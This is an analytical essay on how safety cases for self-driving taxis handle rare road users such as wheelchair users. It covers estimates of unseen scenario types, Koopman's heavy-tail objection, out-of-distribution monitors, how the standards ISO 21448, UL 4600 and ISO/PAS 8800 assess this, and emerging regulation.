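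The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the combined probability of all the missing types. If n observations include f₁ types that appear exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is roughly f₁/n. If 50,000 recorded scenarios include 50 types that appear only once, the chance that the next one is of a new type is about 0.1%. That is ten times the frequency at which the list counted as complete in the coupon calculation. Both results can be right, because many missing types can each be very rare and still have a combined probability of 0.1%.

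The same reasoning applies to the taxi. Ten types seen once each in 10,000 hours suggest that new types will keep appearing at about one per 1,000 hours, which is correct for both of the heavier tails in the table. But this is only an estimate of the current rate. We can't tell from it how many types remain, so we can't tell how much driving it would take to lower the rate.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from types with no examples to types with too few. Their measure is the total probability of states with fewer than a chosen number of examples in the data. A variant weights each state by the harm an error would cause, which suits rare road users better. In both motion data from wearable sensors and data from 275 hospital admissions, they found that about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

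That figure depends heavily on how finely someone divides the data. In one of the sensor datasets, defining states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as the type of activity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and also raised the measure. The 95% comes from a still finer division. A coarse division lowers the measure, and Pal and colleagues point out that it gives only a lower bound. A single state for all pedestrians would therefore again hide the wheelchair users.

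The experiments have two further weaknesses. First, Pal and colleagues calculate their results from observed frequencies, so states absent from the data get zero probability and are left out of the results. Second, the theory assumes independent samples, but the recordings in one dataset are five-second windows that start every two and a half seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their data. A taxi developer who counted video frames as independent samples would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

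Other measures check the data against a description of the ODD. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all the relevant aspects of the ODD. Such a check can expose a gap such as a lack of recordings in rain, but only if the description mentions rain.

Missing evidence can also count against release, as it does in a Bayesian risk assessment described by Kodiak, which develops self-driving lorries. In a sensor example from Werling and colleagues, no failures in 1,000 trials gives an estimated failure probability of one in 1,002, while no failures in ten trials gives one in 12. A little-tested scenario therefore raises the estimated risk until someone tests it more. However, a scenario has to be on the list before it can have an estimate.

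### Koopman's objection

Koopman (2018), in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, argued that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing the failures that occur. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, applied the argument to ISO 21448. They wrote that if triggering events have a heavy tail, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios for high confidence may cost more than any developer can afford, even if all the evidence on known hazards is good.

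A hypothetical developer has 100 million miles of recorded driving, 10 million miles of road tests and 10 billion simulated miles based on the recordings. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. The simulation helps little if the recordings never contained the event. Many such events together can be frequent enough to undermine a claim of one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

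Surprises can also come in clusters. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give the example of unfamiliar-looking pedestrians at Halloween. Suppose the taxi fleet meets people in a certain costume once per million hours on average, which for 1,000 taxis is about six encounters a year. If the encounters were evenly spread, the developer would have two months after the first to fix the problem before the next. If they all happen on 31 October, the fix will come too late for all six.

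In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman still considers the problem unsolved and expects it to remain so for the foreseeable future. Koopman's examples go beyond rare objects. A pedestrian leaning on the pole of a stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole combine the same familiar things, but a car should stop and then drive on in the first case and wait in the second. A list of object types wouldn't capture this difference. Koopman adds that retraining on an edge case may not fix it, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo train its robotaxis to stop for school buses. On this evidence, the heavy-tail calculation above is optimistic because it assumed that every fix works.

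The objection is strong against a safety case that relies on emptying Area 3, but weaker against one that claims only that the remaining surprises are rare or mild enough. Koopman accepts that nobody has to catch every surprise. The replies below are attempts to limit the harm a surprise can cause.

### Handling objects without recognising them

A vehicle can stop for an object without identifying it. A generic obstacle detector, usually based on lidar or radar, reports anything solid in the path. If it lets the taxi respond safely to 95% of the 1,000 unlisted types, dangerous surprises fall from one per 1,000 hours to one per 20,000 hours. Fixing types one at a time would take about 3 million hours of driving to achieve the same reduction.

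Detecting an obstacle isn't enough if the vehicle then tries to drive round a person, as the road sweeper tested by Xing and colleagues did. Some hazards are also hard to detect as obstacles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes robotaxis that dragged downed power lines along a street and one that got stuck in wet concrete. The most serious case involved an ordinary pedestrian in an unexpected place. Another vehicle threw the pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit them, stopped, lost track of them and then pulled over, dragging them along.

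An out-of-distribution monitor flags inputs that look unlike the training data. A simple version flags an image when the network's confidence in its best guess is low. Others measure how far the network's internal features for the image are from those of known classes. When the monitor flags an image, the taxi can slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant for help.

Pal and colleagues point out that a rare but valid input need not look unusual to such a monitor. Koopman similarly says that networks tend to be overconfident on edge cases, so the robotaxi may not request help when it needs it. SMIRK's anomaly filter had the opposite problem. It rejected a construction worker as unlike the training data, and the system ignored the worker. A monitor should therefore make the vehicle more cautious about an unfamiliar object.

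False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose real surprises occur once every 1,000 hours and the monitor flags nearly all of them, but it also raises one false alarm an hour. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and a fleet of 1,000 taxis sends its remote staff about 1,000 requests an hour. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a scene. At 54 km/h, a taxi travels 450 metres in 30 seconds, so it has to make itself safe before anyone can help.

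### Limited ODDs and staged release

A narrower ODD reduces both the number of surprises and the harm they cause. The motorway traffic-jam system that Werling and colleagues describe does not have to handle junctions and is unlikely to encounter a wheelchair user. As with any exclusion from the ODD, though, the developer still has to plan for exceptions.

Koopman and Wagner propose accepting some uncertainty at release and reducing it afterwards. The developer first shows, by as much testing and analysis as is practicable, that it expects the vehicle to be safe enough. It then starts with a small pilot fleet and investigates every incident, including near misses. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a wrong assumption earlier. Koopman and Wagner also require careful engineering and a strong safety culture, and reject later updates as an excuse for low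 initial standards.

For the taxi, a pilot with ten vehicles drives 160 hours a day and has a surprise about every six days, while a fleet of 1,000 would have 16 a day. The pilot therefore exposes far fewer people while the developer checks whether the real rate matches the safety case. However, fixing everything the pilot finds in two months, or about 10,000 hours of driving, lowers that rate by only 1%. The developer can justify expansion if the measured rate is acceptable, but not by claiming that the pilot has found most of the problems.

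### What an update does to the evidence

All of this evidence is specific to one version of the software. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every update, possibly every week, may invalidate earlier driving experience, and that changes in the surroundings can too. Koopman, Kane and Black explain that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that a developer who relies on field testing alone to rule this out has to restart the count of test hours from zero.

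The earlier example of needless braking required 6 million kilometres without an event to show, with 95% confidence, a rate below one in 2 million kilometres. A fleet of 1,000 taxis averaging 25 km/h for 16 hours a day covers 400,000 kilometres a day, so it would take 15 days to cover that distance. If the developer updates the software every week, each version covers only 2.8 million kilometres, enough for at most about 75% confidence. The developer could add up the distances of successive versions to reach 6 million, but that assumes no update made needless braking more frequent, which is what the test was meant to show.

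Not all the evidence expires, and what expires depends on what has changed:

| Evidence | New model, same city | Same model, new city |
|---|---|---|
| List of conditions | Still useful, but the new model may have new weaknesses | Needs a new search |
| How often the taxi meets each class | Still valid | Needs new measurements |
| Miss rates on recorded encounters | Rerun the recordings | Valid only if the new streets look similar |
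| Hours driven without an event | Restart, or argue that the change is harmless | Restart for the new city |
| Settings of the out-of-distribution monitor | Adjust and test again | Check the false alarm rate |

Rerunning recordings takes little effort, so a developer can repeat the test on 600 wheelchair encounters for each new model. The developer should compare the individual misses as well as the totals. Suppose the old model misses two of the 600 and the new model misses a different two. The miss rate is unchanged, but the new model misses two people the old one detected, perhaps because retraining on mobility scooters has changed how it recognises wheels.

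The test set also becomes less informative about anyone else if engineers keep adjusting the model until it detects those 600 people. The same applies to unexpected cases found after release. Once the developer has trained the model on a recording of a missed mobility scooter, a successful rerun shows only that the model has learned that case. To show that the fix works, the developer needs new encounters with other riders and scooters. If the fleet meets that type only once in a million hours, the developer will probably have to stage those encounters.

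## Judging conformity: what is required and what is left open

An assessor reviewing the taxi's finished safety case has to decide whether it addresses wheelchair users or only shows that the detector finds 99.9% of people.

The table marks each step as required, recommended or left to the developer, based on published accounts of the standards. The UL 4600 section numbers come from the 2019 voting version, so an assessor should check them against the third edition.

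| | ISO 21448:2022 | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800:2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing rare conditions | Required (7.3); specific analysis methods recommended | Required: argue that the ontology covers the ODD (8.4) | Required: trace AI safety requirements to triggering conditions or root causes (Clause 9) |
| Targets by class | Left to the developer (6.5) | Left to the developer (8.4.1) | Left to the developer (9.5.4, 9.5.5) |
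| Data by class | Left to the developer (Annex D.2 is informative) | Left to the developer, but data must be "acceptable" (8.5.3) | Required: find and treat gaps that threaten a safety requirement (Clause 11); amounts left to the developer |
| Results by class | Left to the developer (Clause 10) | Left to the developer; false negative and false positive rates required (8.4.1) | Left to the developer (Clause 12), but shortfalls in part of the input space must be reported (Clause 9) |
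| Argument about unknowns | Required (Clause 11) | Required as part of the case for the whole vehicle (Sections 5 and 6); adding up its risks highly recommended (6.1.1.3.a) | Left to the developer, within a required assurance argument (Clause 8) |
| Field monitoring | Required (Clause 13) | Required: safety performance indicators (Section 16) | Required (Clause 14) |

An assessor therefore can't reject a safety case only because it has no figures by class. But the assessor may have grounds to ask for them under other requirements, such as the rule in Clause 7.4 of ISO 21448 against unreasonable risk for specific road users in known scenarios.

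### Who checks, and what they check

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to UL 4600, describes how the standard divided assessment as of September 2021. The development team's own experts assessed the technical substance. An independent assessor, who could work for the same company, then mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable. The second edition, published six months later, changed the assessment requirements, and UL lists the difference between external and independent assessment among the revised topics.

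A pooled miss rate of 0.1% could pass an audit of that kind, since the safety case contains a claim, a number and a supporting test report. The 0.1% may still hide a class that the detector always misses, but that is a technical question and falls mainly to the team that chose the metric. An independent assessor can raise it on grounds of completeness, since UL describes assessments in the first edition as checking that the safety case is "reasonably complete and well formed". A case that merges wheelchair users with pedestrians without evidence for doing so is arguably incomplete.

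UL 4600 gives the assessor no pass mark, and UL says the standard also sets no requirements for ethical decisions about releasing a product. In the earlier example, giving each class half the risk budget made an encounter with the taxi 1,000 times as dangerous for a wheelchair user as for someone on foot. An assessor could find that split indefensible and still have to conclude that the safety case conforms.

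People outside the company learn even less. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case, and the assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but not what the safety case contains, so a city council reading the report won't find the miss rate for wheelchair users.

ISO/PAS 8800 has no general pass mark either, because ISO considers it impossible to set detailed process or product requirements for so many uses of AI. Clause 5 sets the requirements for conformity in about a page, and the introduction refers readers to that clause for how the document tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 lets developers leave a requirement unmet if they show that it doesn't apply or give an acceptable rationale. For ISO/PAS 8800 too, the assessor should ask which requirements the developer has set aside and why.

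The assessor can then work through the work products listed at the end of each of Clauses 7 to 15. Clause 8.7 covers the evaluation of the assurance argument. For a rare class, the most revealing documents are probably the dataset safety analysis and the test results. If the analysis shows a shortage of wheelchair users at night and the test results don't cover them, the assessor has found a gap without a numerical limit.

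### Questions that expose a pooled score

The following questions are one way to find out whether a claim about rare classes has evidence behind it.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Which types of object does each class in the results contain? | Wheelchair users count as pedestrians, and the test labels don't distinguish them. |
| 2. How many different people and encounters does each result rest on? | The developer gives only a number of images, or one total for all classes. |
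| 3. How often does the system miss each class per encounter, at the threshold the vehicle uses? | The only figure is an mAP or a miss rate per frame. |
| 4. Which objects did testers leave out of the count? | The rules exclude a much larger share of wheelchair users than of people on foot. |
| 5. How does each limit follow from the vehicle's acceptance criterion? | The limit is a round number with no calculation. |
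| 6. Did testers measure the complete system? | The results cover the network without its filter or tracker. |
| 7. Which perception components did the safety analysis leave out? | The only reason given is a QM label. |
| 8. Which field measurement would show that the claim about this class is false? | The indicator combines all road users. |

The fourth question takes the most research to answer. Hoss (2023) gives a checklist of choices that determine what testers count as a hit or a miss. They include the labelling policy, the sensors' fields of view, the treatment of hidden objects, the area considered relevant to safety and the rules for matching detections to objects.

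Suppose testers record 200 encounters with wheelchair users and exclude 60 in which a parked car hides most of the person. The detector missed 40 of those 60 people and two of the other 140. The reported miss rate is 1.4%, but over all 200 encounters it is 21%. The exclusion may be justified, for example if no sensor could have detected the person. In that case, the developer should explain in the safety case how the taxi avoids hitting someone it can't detect, perhaps by slowing down beside parked cars.

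Misses can also go uncounted when each component is judged only against its own requirements. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the requirement on pedestrian recognition applies only once the radar has detected an object. If the radar misses a person, the car won't brake, but the recognition component hasn't violated its requirement. An assessor has to check that someone counts these cases for the whole vehicle.

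For the third and fifth questions, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a good example from aviation. The aircraft must recognise a particular type of airport sign while taxiing. The paper uses a fault tree to derive the requirement that the sign be missed in fewer than two in 10,000 taxi operations. The system confirms a sign once it has detected it in enough images, and this rule links the requirement to the network's miss rate per image.

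Suppose the camera takes ten images and three detections are enough. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in 22% of images and still meet the limit. An assessor can trace that figure from the hazard down to the network and challenge the assumption of independence. But the limit is an average over operations, so an aircraft could miss one badly placed sign every time and still meet it, provided it passed that sign in fewer than one operation in 5,000.

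If the developer answers one of these questions badly, it hasn't supported its claim about the class, although the detector may still be safe. The assessor can then ask for the missing evidence or for a narrower claim.

### What developers publish

Public safety cases give an assessor little to compare against. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Uber's self-driving unit released its safety case framework in July 2019. But a framework mainly sets out what a company has to argue, and an assessor also needs the evidence.

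The publications from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier mostly describe methods. Neither Hawkins, Werling and colleagues nor the Qualcomm engineers give measured miss rates by class of road user for a vehicle on sale. SMIRK's developers broke down their results, but those results were for simulated figures in a research system.

Companies may well have such figures but keep them private, which UL 4600 allows. An assessor with access to a company's records should therefore ask for them, even if no comparable figures are public.

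### What regulators ask for

Regulators are also moving towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, which take effect in January 2027 according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, each for countries under a different treaty. Manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, and UN News (2026) reports that the rules also set a shared method for validating vehicles.

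The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft is built around a safety case instead of a single performance metric. An authority that has to approve the taxi will therefore face much the same difficulty as UL 4600's assessor. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

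Much of the detail is still under discussion. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that the examples in the official guidance are not compulsory and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits. In a paper of 30 September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom points out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements without matching assessment provisions and some assessment provisions without matching requirements. An assessor could therefore have to enforce a requirement without instructions on how to check it.

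Three other papers from October 2026 on the same site bear on rare classes:

- The Netherlands proposes regulating AI through a company's management system, aligned with ISO 21448 among other standards. Authorities wouldn't need AI test procedures for each product or have to re-approve every model update. An update that made the taxi miss more wheelchair users would then depend on the company's own checks to stop it.
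- The UK and its vehicle approval agency consider letting suppliers get approval for an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. They list withheld information as a possible problem. A carmaker might not learn, for example, that the supplier tested only people on foot.
- Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model may produce no list of detected objects, so an assessor couldn't count its misses by class and would have to test whether the vehicle stops for a wheelchair user.

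The earlier UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in the provisional version of ISO 21448. This brings the standard's ideas into the approval process but does not make conformity a condition of approval.

The European Union's regulation for fully automated vehicles combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer. The documents must demonstrate that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users in the relevant scenarios. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An assessor could use either of these general rules to ask about wheelchair users, but neither specifies a miss rate.

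In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation, planned to run for a year, and the possible topics include safety cases and testing methods. A developer can follow UL 4600 to organise its evidence, but the guidance won't require it to.

China has gone furthest towards compulsory tests. Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that the country's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems replaces a voluntary one and comes into force on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, authorities will review the company's safety capability and audit its safety dossier, and third parties will run confirmatory tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads. These tests could expose a false claim about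 wheelchair users that a document audit would miss, if the test scenarios include a wheelchair user.

### Two criticisms from 2026

The Qualcomm engineers argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that companies wrongly treat components with a QM label as harmless. In their example, a car with a hands-off motorway driving function is on a similar road next to a motorway. The car's system incorrectly places it on the motorway and offers the function. The driver accepts, and the car may leave its lane and hit something.

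Under ISO 26262, the engineers rate both the severity and the controllability of this event at the second of three levels, and the probability of the situation as low, which gives a rating of QM. If the situation were common, the same severity and controllability would give level B, so only its rarity keeps the component out of the stricter categories. ISO 21448 does not use frequency at this stage, so it still requires an assessment of the remaining risk.

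This is a good objection to using QM as a filter, and it applies directly to rare road users. But the engineers assume, without showing it, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The example therefore shows that someone has to do the analysis, but not whether the function is dangerous.

ISO 21448 already requires this analysis, so the fault lies largely with companies that skip it. But teams could make the same mistake under ISO/PAS 8800, which applies only if someone has allocated safety requirements to the AI. A team that stops at the QM label and allocates none may conclude that it doesn't need the standard's data analysis either. The seventh audit question is meant to catch this.

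Pavlitska and colleagues compare how far nine standards and laws cover five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing demands, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. They find ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning but conclude that the standards together don't fully cover these limitations. Rare classes belong mainly under generalisation, meaning performance on data unlike the training data.

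Their comparison is too coarse to show how well a standard protects a rare class. Their table credits UL 4600 with covering all five limitations, yet a developer can meet its requirement on perception metrics with a pooled miss rate. They also write that ISO 21448 doesn't explicitly mention deep neural networks, which gives little idea of its annex on machine learning. One objection to the whole approach is that UL 4600 is meant to be independent of technology, so its value depends on the argument it requires and not on how many weaknesses it names.

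Pavlitska and colleagues say that an attacker could cause a crash by putting an object that is missing from the network's training data in front of a vehicle, and they rate this risk as high. The earlier calculations assumed that the taxi encounters rare objects by chance at a steady rate, but someone who knows that it ignores a certain object can cause the encounter at any time. The scope of UL 4600 includes physical attacks, so a developer can't rely on an object's rarity alone if people could easily exploit the weakness.

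### Flexible standards or numerical minimums?

One argument for flexibility is that vehicles differ widely. A limit on missed wheelchair users that suits a city taxi would make little sense for a motorway lorry, and a limit on camera misses could penalise a vehicle that relies on lidar. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* answers the complaint that a standard came too early by noting that UL 4600 requires no particular technology or design.

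Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, go further and favour open standards and regulations as guidelines without legal force, which they argue encourages new approaches and continuous improvement. They also criticise automotive standards for covering data and the system's life cycle less well than general AI standards do. Their survey appeared in November 2024, a month before ISO/PAS 8800, which fills part of that gap with its clauses on datasets and operation.

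Fixed tests can also miss triggering conditions. The *IVASA Test Protocol for Basic Driving* (2026), a track-test protocol from the Southeast Asian car-safety programme ASEAN NCAP, specifies background light of at most 5 lux at night and rain of about 3.5 millimetres an hour, which makes results comparable between vehicles. But it also rules out driving parallel to direct sunlight, so a car can pass without facing a low sun, one of the most familiar triggering conditions for a camera.

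The case for minimums is that flexible standards let the developer choose both the target and the evidence. An assessor who mainly checks completeness and traceability has little basis for rejecting a lax target if the calculation behind it is well documented. A published minimum would also let outsiders compare vehicles, which they can't do when safety cases are confidential.

It is hard to choose a number that a tester can verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the taxi misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users takes about 300 independent encounters without a miss. That many encounters are feasible on a test track, but 1% is twice the miss rate that the invented risk budget allows. Showing that the taxi misses no more than one in 100,000, the rate for people on foot in the equal-rate example, would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss. Any minimum that a test laboratory can check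 will therefore be looser than many developers need, and some developers may treat it as their target.

A minimum could still be useful as a screening test. Suppose a regulator requires every city taxi to stop for a wheelchair user in 30 staged night-time crossings, with different people, chairs and streets. A taxi that fails to stop in 20% of such crossings has about a 0.1% chance of passing. The test also works for an end-to-end system, because it measures what the vehicle does. But a taxi that fails in 1% of crossings would pass 74% of the time, so the developer would still need a safety case with a stricter target for wheelchair users.
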